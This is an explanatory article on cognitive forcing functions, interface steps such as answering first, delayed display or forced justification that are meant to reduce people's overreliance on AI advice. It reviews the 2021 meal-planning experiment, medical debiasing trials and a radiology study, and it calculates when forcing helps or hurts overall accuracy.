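# Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction against overreliance on AI recommendations

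## What cognitive forcing functions are and what they are meant to prevent

A cognitive forcing function is a step that a procedure or an interface imposes at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgment and make the person reason about the case. Designers put such steps into decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. Doctors use these systems to choose treatments, banks to judge loan applications, and armed forces to select targets. The step may require the user to record an answer before seeing the system's, wait for the system's answer, ask for it, or give a reason for accepting it.

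Cognitive forcing functions exist because people often accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea from medicine to AI advice. They started from earlier studies, which found that people with AI advice usually decide better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone. If the person and the AI each caught some of the other's mistakes, together they should do better than either alone. Buçinca and colleagues argued that this doesn't happen partly because people accept wrong AI advice and make errors they would have avoided by themselves.

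### Four outcomes and two error rates

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Two of them are mistakes. Overreliance means accepting a recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one when it is right. Suppose a machine advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right, and one user responds like this:

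| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 (correct decision) | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Machine wrong | 12 (overreliance) | 8 (correct decision) | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the user rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Because the two rates have different denominators, neither can be calculated from the overall acceptance rate (84%) alone. The user gets 80 questions right, the same number as the machine alone, because she caught eight of its errors but rejected eight of its right answers.

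If a forcing function cuts her overreliance from 60% to 40% but raises her underreliance from 10% to 15%, she catches 12 of the machine's errors and discards 12 of its correct answers, so her score is still 80. In general, if the machine is right with probability *p*, and *o* and *u* are the overreliance and underreliance rates, the user's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). One extra percentage point of underreliance cancels a four-point reduction in overreliance when the machine is right 80% of the time, and a nineteen-point reduction when it is right 95% of the time. In an experiment, a fall in overreliance alone therefore doesn't show whether people decided better overall. On questions with more than two possible answers, rejecting the machine's wrong answer helps less, because the user can pick another wrong one. A designer might still want the trade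 if accepting a bad recommendation does far more damage than refusing a good one.

Overreliance and underreliance are counts of what people did, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may explain those counts. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a pharmacist stops reading prescriptions closely because the software flags the dangerous ones. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it is better than one's own judgment. A high overreliance rate does not prove automation bias, because a user who studies a wrong recommendation carefully, finds it convincing and accepts it is counted the same way as one who accepts it without checking.

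The overreliance rate also doesn't measure how many errors the AI's advice caused. The user in the example accepted 12 wrong recommendations, but she might have made some of those mistakes without AI. To find out how many, an experimenter needs a comparable group of people who answer the same questions unaided. If they get 7 of the 20 wrong on average, the advice accounts for about 5 of her 12 errors. The questions must be the same because those the AI gets wrong may also be harder than average for people. Buçinca and colleagues used this design in their meal-planning experiment. They counted how often participants agreed with the AI on questions where it was wrong, and had other participants answer those questions unaided. The unaided group's accuracy is also a natural target for a forcing function. One that removed all of the AI's bad influence would bring users back up to that level on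 those questions, and there is no obvious reason to expect much more.

### Why explanations often fail

Explaining an AI's recommendations, for years the standard remedy for overreliance, has worked less well than designers expected. They assumed that users who could see the grounds for a recommendation would notice when the grounds were bad. The most common account of why explanations fall short comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological models that divides thinking into two modes. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good enough answer. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People spend most of the day in System 1 because it takes little effort and mostly works, and experts owe much of their skill to rapid pattern recognition. It leads to mistakes when a case does not fit the rule of thumb and nothing prompts the person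 to slow down.

Buçinca and colleagues proposed that people who see many AI recommendations mostly form a single opinion of the AI and act on that, instead of weighing each recommendation. If so, explanations do little good, because an explanation exposes an error only when the user reads and tests it, which is the effort people avoid. Some studies they cite suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, so an explanation would raise trust even in a wrong answer. Their experiment recorded choices and ratings but not which mode of thinking people used, so dual-process theory remains an interpretation of the behaviour.

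A simpler explanation for overreliance is that checking takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative AI conversation, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Tracing a proposed route on a map is quick, but checking a claim that a scan shows an early tumour may take about as long as reading the scan. On this view, users who skip the explanation are sensibly saving effort, and a designer could help them by making answers easier to verify. The two explanations are compatible, and both give a reason to try forcing functions. A user who has already worked out her own answer has done most of the work of checking, and comparing it with the machine's takes only a moment.

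### Origins in medical diagnosis

Cognitive forcing functions come from research on why doctors misdiagnose. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, published a paper on "cognitive forcing strategies" in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. He believed that many diagnostic errors arise from biases in reasoning rather than from ignorance, and he catalogued 32 biases that might affect a diagnosis. One is search satisficing, in which a doctor finds one fracture on an X-ray and stops looking for another. Another is availability bias, in which a common or recently seen disease comes to mind so easily that the doctor misses a rarer one. A forcing strategy is a step the doctor learns to take on recognising a situation where a bias is likely, such as always searching for a second fracture after finding the first. A decade later, *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013)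 set out the dual-process theory behind this approach.

Other devices in medicine serve the same purpose. A checklist makes the doctor go through items that a quick judgment would skip. A diagnostic time-out makes her pause and reconsider before she settles on an answer. She may also have to name an alternative diagnosis and explicitly rule it out. These functions are built into the procedure, so they prompt the doctor even if she doesn't think of them, whereas she has to remember Croskerry's strategies and notice when to use them. Buçinca and colleagues made the same distinction and cited studies in which steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than classroom teaching did.

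Controlled trials have given the medical programme uneven support. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) compared 145 senior medical students who learned forcing strategies in a 90-minute seminar with 46 who had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed test cases hidden in an ordinary examination. Where a case had two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained ones searched for the second. In cases designed to provoke availability bias, 45% of each group found the uncommon correct answer. However, the researchers assigned whole teaching rotations to one condition or the other without randomizing, and they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Because the trial tested a seminar, it is also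 much better evidence about whether students remember to use a strategy than about what happens when an interface requires the step.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, came closer to that. They randomized doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without the SLOW checklist: are you sure, what is lacking, what if the opposite were true, what is the worst case? Participants given the checklist had to complete it before they could move on. They got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 for the other group, a difference well within chance. They did not take significantly longer either, and the researchers wondered whether they had just clicked through the checklist. The plan had called for about 168 participants, but only 76 of 300 recruits gave usable answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.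 In separate interviews, people who tried the tool felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate, but their impressions are poor evidence that it did.

Reflection can also lead people to abandon correct answers. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 students to diagnose four cases. Some gave their first impression. The rest listed either two or six alternative diagnoses in a table, noted the evidence for and against each, and then chose. First impressions were right 47% of the time. Final answers after reflection were right 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six, but these differences were not statistically significant. The students who reflected changed their minds in 70 cases, and in 40 of those they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The correct diagnosis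 appeared in their tables about 70% of the time, so they often considered the right answer but didn't choose it.

This result surprised the field somewhat, because a 2016 systematic review by Lambe and colleagues had found guided reflection to be the most consistently successful method, with benefits in five studies. The review covered 28 studies, mostly of students and early-career doctors, and the other studies gave mixed results. One trial is especially suggestive for interface design. Practising doctors diagnosed a case, struck out the detail that had led them to their answer, and diagnosed the case again. Their errors fell significantly, whereas a warning about misleading details had no effect. Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues pooled 26 studies in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.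 Training can also help. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases.

Critics doubt the premise that biases in quick judgment cause many errors. Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University, who also worked on the Sherbino trial, argued with his co-authors in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) that nobody has firmly established how much biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They concluded from the evidence that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge gives small but consistent gains. Sherbino and colleagues added that novices may already reason slowly and analytically, which would leave little quick judgment to interrupt. I think this objection applies well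 beyond medicine.

 

A forcing function can only prompt people to use knowledge they already have, so a user who could not have solved the case alone gains little from being made to think about it.

The medical trials are only indirect evidence about AI advice. In diagnosis, doctors have to interrupt their own quick judgments, whereas users of a decision-support system have to interrupt the habit of deferring to the system's judgment. Studies of how clinicians think also still come mainly from experiments and simulations, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*.

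### The main forms

Forcing functions are a kind of friction, which is any deliberate addition of time or effort to a decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives an extra click and a disclaimer as examples of friction. Both slow people down, but a user can dismiss either without thinking about the case. A forcing function is meant to direct the added effort toward judging the case, and research on AI advice has concentrated on four ways of doing this.

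In a commit-first design, the user records a judgment before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. This is mainly meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgment toward it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation after making an unassisted decision. They also expected that disagreement with the AI would make users curious about its reasons. The risk is that users will defend their recorded answers against better advice, which would lead to underreliance.

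Delayed display withholds the AI's answer for a set time. The user is supposed to form a hypothesis while waiting and then check whether the AI's explanation supports it, but the delay doesn't ensure that she does either.

On-demand display shows the machine's answer only when the user asks for it. Buçinca and colleagues considered it a light form of forcing and reasoned that people would pay more attention to an explanation they had requested. They also pointed to reactance, the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke when it contradicts a person's first idea. Reactance makes people reject good advice, so this part of the rationale concerns underreliance. The design also complicates measurement, since overreliance may fall simply because fewer people saw the wrong recommendations.

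Forced justification requires the user to state a reason before accepting or rejecting the machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists it as one way forcing functions can reduce overreliance. It resembles the medical rule that a doctor must rule out an alternative. The user cannot easily write a reason specific to the case without examining the case, although most text boxes will accept a stock phrase.

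All four forms depend on a person thinking when interrupted, and people differ in how willing they are to do so. Psychologists measure part of this difference as need for cognition, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thought. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was greatest among participants low in need for cognition.

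## The 2021 meal-planning experiment that tested three forcing functions

Before 2021, the case for cognitive forcing functions came mostly from medicine. Buçinca and colleagues knew of no design intended to reduce overreliance on AI that had been shown to work, so they tested three forcing functions against two ordinary ways of presenting AI advice. They predicted that forcing would help people on the questions the AI got wrong, that this would raise overall accuracy, and that people would prefer the interfaces that protected them least from the AI's mistakes. The results supported the first prediction but not the second. The evidence for the third is weaker than later retellings suggest.

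### The task and the simulated AI

Judges and doctors are hard to recruit for experiments, so the researchers chose a decision that most adults can attempt. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They were given a list of about ten ingredients to choose what to remove, some of which were not on the plate, and a second list of about ten to choose the substitute. One ingredient in each meal had far more carbohydrates than the others. Participants guessing at random would find it about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

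The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its answers in advance to control how often it failed and in what way. On three quarters of the questions, it recognised the high-carbohydrate ingredient and recommended replacing it. On the rest, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which had few. For a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, for example, it might fail to list the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Participants could catch this error in a few seconds by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. If people overrely on AI mainly because checking is laborious, explanations should have worked well here.

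Along with the list, the AI's explanation showed four substitutes, each with an estimated reduction in carbohydrates and a flavour similarity score. The score was the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either. The researchers ranked substitutes by the harmonic mean of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity, an average that is low whenever either figure is low. They counted a whole swap as correct only if the participant removed the right ingredient and chose its top-ranked substitute. People working alone and people whose AI had picked the wrong ingredient never saw this ranking. Finding the main carbohydrate source is therefore the cleaner measure of whether someone noticed the AI's mistake.

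### Six ways of presenting the advice

In the no-AI condition, participants had only the photograph and the two lists. Two conditions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. The other three conditions offered the same suggestion and explanation on demand, after participants had committed to their own answer, or after a delay. The delay lasted 30 seconds, during which participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. Earlier work had suggested that people decide better with a slow algorithm.

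The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches earned a $3 bonus. Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions, each under a different condition, and rated the system after each block. In each block, the first question was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The session took 15 minutes on average, although waiting through every delay in a delayed-display block would have taken six and a half minutes.

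The analysis covers 199 people. The researchers excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, and 49 who, on more than 55% of questions, chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. The second exclusion may make the unaided group look somewhat more capable, relative to the others, than it really was. Careless workers who just clicked on the AI's suggestion always named something on the plate and so stayed in the sample, while equally careless workers without AI were more likely to be excluded.

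### Results when the AI was wrong

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two explanation designs and the three forcing designs for their main comparison. The results for finding the main carbohydrate source were:

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion, AI wrong (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
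| Made a different mistake, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

On questions that the AI got wrong, people working alone found the main carbohydrate source 49% of the time, while people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation found it 8% of the time, slightly less than guessing would achieve. The forcing functions raised this to 27% and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. The share of other mistakes hardly changed, so the drop in overreliance translated almost entirely into correct answers, even though people had about ten options to choose from.

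Accuracy was 49% in the unaided group but 8% among participants who saw wrong advice with an explanation. Forcing recovered 19 of those 41 percentage points, a little under half. The unaided group did better on these questions than on the full set, so the questions weren't unusually hard, and many participants could have answered them correctly without the AI.

The benefit was smaller for the whole swap. When the AI was wrong, 18% of unaided answers were fully correct, compared with 3% under the explanation designs and 9% under forcing. The rise from 3% to 9% was statistically significant, but overreliance for the whole swap fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The claim that forcing reduces overreliance therefore depends on the first of the participant's two choices.

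The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment had little power to detect differences between them. The analysis covered 663 decisions made with wrong advice. At three per block, that is 221 blocks across five designs, or about 44 per design. With so few people each facing three wrong suggestions, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between commit-first and delayed display. The published results also do not separate on-demand users who read the advice critically from those who never asked for it.

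### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Across all questions, people with forcing functions found the main carbohydrate source 57% of the time and people with plain explanations 56% of the time, a difference well within chance. Both groups did better than the unaided group (42%) but much worse than the AI (75%). Someone who accepted every correct AI suggestion and matched the unaided group's accuracy on the other questions would have scored about 87%.

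The published averages suggest where forcing lost what it had gained. Buçinca and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right, and none of the calculations from here to the end of the discussion of break-even accuracy are theirs. Because the AI was right on nine of every twelve questions, overall accuracy *a* is 0.75*r* + 0.25*w*, where *r* and *w* are the user's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Solving for *r* gives:

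- Explanation designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%
- Forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67%

When the AI is right, finding the main carbohydrate source means agreeing with it, so these figures are also acceptance rates. People who saw plain explanations accepted 72% of right suggestions and 64% of wrong ones, which means they could barely tell the two apart. People with forcing functions accepted 67% of right suggestions and 48% of wrong ones. Underreliance, the share of right suggestions people rejected, was therefore 33% with forcing functions, up from 28% with plain explanations.

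Forcing improved people's judgment by making them more selective as well as more sceptical, widening the gap between the two acceptance rates from 8 points to 19. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, distinguishes reliance in general from appropriate reliance, in which people adopt only correct advice or can tell correct advice from incorrect. Which suggestions people reject can matter more than how many they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a user who follows it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be as high as 100% if the user overrides only the AI's errors, or as low as 33% if she overrides only its correct answers. In the meal experiment, the added selectivity gained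 19 points on a quarter of the questions and lost 5 points on the other three quarters, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

### The accuracy at which forcing stops paying

The same figures give a break-even point. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p* and people behave as they did in the experiment. Forcing then adds 0.19(1 − *p*) to their accuracy and subtracts 0.05*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05), or about 79%. Below that level forcing raises overall accuracy, and above it forcing lowers it:

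| AI accuracy | Explanation designs | Forcing designs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| 75% (the experiment) | 56% | 57% | +1 point |
| 79% | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 63% | −3 points |
| 95% | 69% | 65% | −4 points |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing functions would prevent about 10 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and cause about 48. They could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That ratio is plausible for some medical decisions, but not for choosing a side dish.

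The 79% figure is very rough. If forcing raises accuracy by *g* on the questions the AI gets wrong and by *d* over all questions, the break-even accuracy is 0.75*g* / (*g* − *d*). Here *g* is 19 points and *d* is only 1 point, so a small error in *d* changes the result a lot. The paper gives averages to the nearest percentage point, and rounding alone would allow any value from 75% to 84%. Sampling error matters more. Each overall average has a standard error of about 2 points, so the standard error of *d* is about 3 points if the two groups are treated as independent. Moving *d* by one standard error puts the break-even point at about 68% or 94%. If *d* moved two standard errors in forcing's favour, there would be no break-even point, because forcing would not lower accuracy on the questions the AI gets right. The averages also come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between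 participants, so they may not combine exactly as the formula assumes.

The results were less favourable on the stricter measure, accuracy for the whole swap. Forcing raised accuracy from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% without, a difference that was not significant either. With these figures, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 56%, well below the AI's accuracy in the experiment.

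People would also behave differently with a more accurate AI. Those who had seen a system succeed 95 times in 100 would probably accept more of its answers, right and wrong, whether or not the interface forced them to think first. Forcing them to think might then do less harm, because they would rarely reject good advice, or it might help less, because they would have stopped expecting errors. The table therefore can't be used to predict how a 95%-accurate system would perform.

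### Did people dislike the forcing functions?

Buçinca and colleagues had good reasons to expect that they would. They cite research on teaching in which students preferred passive instruction and believed they learned more from it, although they learned more from active classes that demanded effort. To test for a similar pattern, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

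| Statement | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity rating differed significantly between the explanation and forcing designs. Trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but chance could explain the differences, and people found the task no more difficult. They clearly preferred forcing to having no AI.

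The case for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. Higher trust and stronger preference were both associated with worse performance on the questions the AI got wrong. Higher trust was also associated with more overreliance, and people who found the task difficult were better at finding the main carbohydrate source when the AI had missed it. Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. However, neither the ratings nor overreliance differed significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives no statistical basis for ranking them on either measure.

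The correlations could also have arisen without any forcing. People who trust an AI tend to follow it, so they do badly when it is wrong. Performance may also have affected trust, because participants gave their ratings after each block, when those who had spotted mistakes had reason to trust the AI less. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the carbohydrate source when the AI was right, even though following its suggestion would have given them the correct answer. This result fits the trade-off particularly badly. Perhaps some participants paid little attention and gave generous ratings.

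Later accounts have made the finding sound firmer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective interventions as often "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". Participants did rate forcing as more complex, but nobody asked them about frustration. Lower trust isn't obviously a drawback when the AI gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Still, Buçinca and colleagues reasonably warned that people who can choose their tools may avoid ones that make them think, which a 15-minute paid session can't test.

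### Who benefited

Any feature that demands effort may help most the people who already like making an effort. Buçinca and colleagues checked for this by giving participants four items from the standard questionnaire on need for cognition and dividing them into two groups at the median score. High scorers were better at the task in general and found the main carbohydrate source 67% of the time, against 44% for low scorers. On the questions the AI got wrong, the two groups changed as follows between the explanation and forcing designs:

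| AI wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 8% to 29% | 9% to 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% to 57% | 50% to 37% (not significant) |
| Got the whole swap right | 2% to 11% | 3% to 6% (not significant) |

The researchers concluded that forcing benefited high scorers more, and worried that such designs would widen the gap between people. The whole-swap results suggest the same. But low scorers also improved by 17 points at finding the main carbohydrate source, compared with 21 for high scorers, and both gains were statistically significant.

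A significant result in only one group also doesn't show that the groups differ. That requires a test of the difference between their gains, which the paper doesn't report. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference at 4 points for finding the ingredient (standard error about 8) and 6 points for the whole swap (standard error about 4). Neither would be significant by the usual standard, so the experiment does not establish whether need for cognition changes how well forcing works.

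Given plain explanations, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredients, while low scorers accepted only 50%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if overreliance came mainly from reluctance to think. Low scorers made more mistakes of other kinds, which accounted for 38% of their answers, compared with 16% for high scorers. Calculating accuracy on the remaining questions as before suggests that low scorers also accepted only about 57% of the AI's correct suggestions, against 85% for high scorers. They seem to have paid less attention to the AI overall. Because the site pays people by the task, a low score may partly identify workers who are in a hurry.

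With forcing, people who scored high in need for cognition gave lower ratings. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant declines, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that designers might give stricter forcing functions to low scorers, who might gain more from them and still accept them.

Later findings on need for cognition are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan applications to judge and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between high and low scorers. They compared kinds of explanation but did not test forcing. They suggested that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex. By contrast, in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de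 Jong and colleagues (2025) report that people high in need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations in route-finding and proofreading tasks. The psychiatric study mentioned earlier, in which forcing failed most clearly among low scorers, also supports the original concern.

On-demand display may be a poor choice for people low in need for cognition, because those who don't ask for the AI's help miss its good advice as well as its bad advice. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two exercise plans for a fictional person, and those low in need for cognition seldom asked for help when they had to request it.

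The 2024 study also gives some reason to doubt that overreliance shows a failure to think. One of its formats gave the AI's explanation without a recommendation, so that people would have to work out the answer, and it produced more overreliance than the other formats. Yet low scorers whose support consisted largely of such explanations did better on later unaided questions than those whose support aimed only at immediate accuracy, though a second, larger experiment did not replicate this gain. If people can engage with an explanation, learn from it and still be misled by it, the lower overreliance in 2021 does not by itself prove that the forcing functions made people think harder.

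### How far the results carry

These results come from one short task done by crowd workers who lost nothing by answering wrongly. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged that limit but expected their results to generalise, because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts. That is a good reason to think experts will overrely on AI, but a weaker reason to think the same remedy will work for them, since experts have more knowledge to draw on and less time to pause. The task was also too short, at fifteen minutes, to show whether people learn to click through a forcing step once it becomes routine. Some later experiments have failed to reproduce the benefit, including one in *AI Watchdog* that required a written response during longer AI conversations.

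The result is more relevant to practice because participants made an actual decision and were free to ignore the explanation, as they are in most software. Researchers sometimes evaluate explanations with a proxy task instead, such as asking people to predict the AI's answer, which makes them study the AI. Buçinca and colleagues argued that proxy tasks act as a strong forcing function and so make explanations look more useful than they are.

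They also proposed avoiding the drawbacks they had found by using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The break-even calculation supports this. A system that is 95% accurate overall may be much less accurate on cases it has marked as uncertain, so forcing could help in those cases even if it would do harm in others.

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues tested a related scheme that varied the kind of help from question to question. They trained it on data from 142 people using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from past outcomes which action works best in each situation. The version trained for accuracy tended to show a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right, and no help when the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 316 people, this version led to more correct decisions than always showing the AI's answer. Participants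 with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with it, higher than people alone (59%) or the AI alone (71%). A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the improvement over always showing the answer.

However, the researchers gave the program data on whether the AI was right on each question. They used this as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty and acknowledged that it was unrealistic. A deployed system would have to estimate its chance of error, and mistakes in that estimate would cause it to withhold some good advice and show some bad advice.

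## Clinicians who judge before or after they see the AI's answer

A commit-first design is the same for every case, so no one has to predict when the AI will be wrong. The meal-planning experiment tested it only on crowd workers, but two later experiments tested it on clinicians, who have more knowledge to bring to a first judgment.

### Anchoring on advice

The argument for having clinicians answer first rests on anchoring. Chapman and Johnson (1999) describe a demonstration in which college-educated people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and considered whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year. They then guessed the actual year, which was 451. The phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses, although they were obviously irrelevant. Advice is harder to handle than a phone number because people should adjust their answers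 toward it when it is good.

Psychologists mostly study advice with the judge-adviser system. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits this system to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and gives a final answer. Researchers usually measure the advice's influence by dividing how far the judge's estimate moved by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she guesses that a stranger is 40, hears 50 and settles on 43, she has given the advice a weight of 30%.

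Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared judging before seeing advice with judging after seeing it in five studies. In one, 1,232 people guessed ages from photographs, and some received badly wrong advice, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw this advice first anchored on it and became less accurate. Good advice also helped less when it came first, because people took it as a starting point and adjusted away from it. Overall, people who guessed first were more accurate, though advice in either order was better than none.

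The same research suggests that commit-first designs may lead clinicians to dismiss good advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that people who made a guess before seeing advice trusted it when it was close to their guess and tended to ignore it when it was far away. This works well if distant advice is usually bad. But if the adviser is more accurate than the judge, a large disagreement more often means that the judge is wrong and has anchored on her first answer.

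### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings each image showed. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise. The researchers counted a finding as present if it had been reported by at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who labelled the image earlier.

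When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Findings near the 60% cutoff give more convincing evidence of anchoring, because a finding rated at 59% hardly differs from one rated at 60%, but only the second gets a flag. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when the flag was visible from the start and by 11 points when it appeared later. Most of this difference came from findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings, the two groups agreed with the AI's flags almost equally often (67% and 65%).

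Fogliato and colleagues also compared cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. They used only the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, since the correct answers were most reliable there:

| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer, AI right (underreliance) | 4% | 6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, AI wrong (overreliance) | 38% | 34% |
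| Reported an absent finding, AI right | 4% | 6% |
| Reported an absent finding, AI wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a present finding, AI right | 11% | 8% |
| Missed a present finding, AI wrong | 27% | 25% |

The first two rows can be calculated from the published accuracy figures because the questions were yes-or-no. Answering first reduced overreliance by 4 points and raised underreliance by 2. The break-even calculation from the meal experiment gives 4 / (4 + 2), so answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 67% of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings. However, the differences are small compared with their standard errors, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% when the AI's answer was shown from the start and 90% when the radiologist answered first.

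This is largely because the radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's output. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgments, including only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They mostly worked as if they had no AI, so their lower overreliance is weak evidence of how critically they weighed its advice.

For each finding, the radiologists could say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion, and the order also affected how often they did. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a sign that radiologists who saw the AI's output earlier considered it more seriously. A disagreement that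 leads a doctor to consult a colleague is useful even if she keeps her answer, so fewer consultations would be a real disadvantage of answering first. The standard errors are large, though, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

Answering first did not take measurably longer, but it made the AI seem less useful. Radiologists called the AI helpful for 17% of images when they had answered first and for 36% when they had not. When asked whether it made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 if they had answered first and 4.2 if they had not. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis is tiring, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

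The two groups had only eight and eleven radiologists, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. The radiologists had one image per animal and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Every answer defaulted to "no", which made it easy to move on without reconsidering a finding. The researchers had also chosen images on which experts disagreed, so some of the AI's apparent errors may have been defensible readings.

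### Correct judgments that did not survive wrong advice

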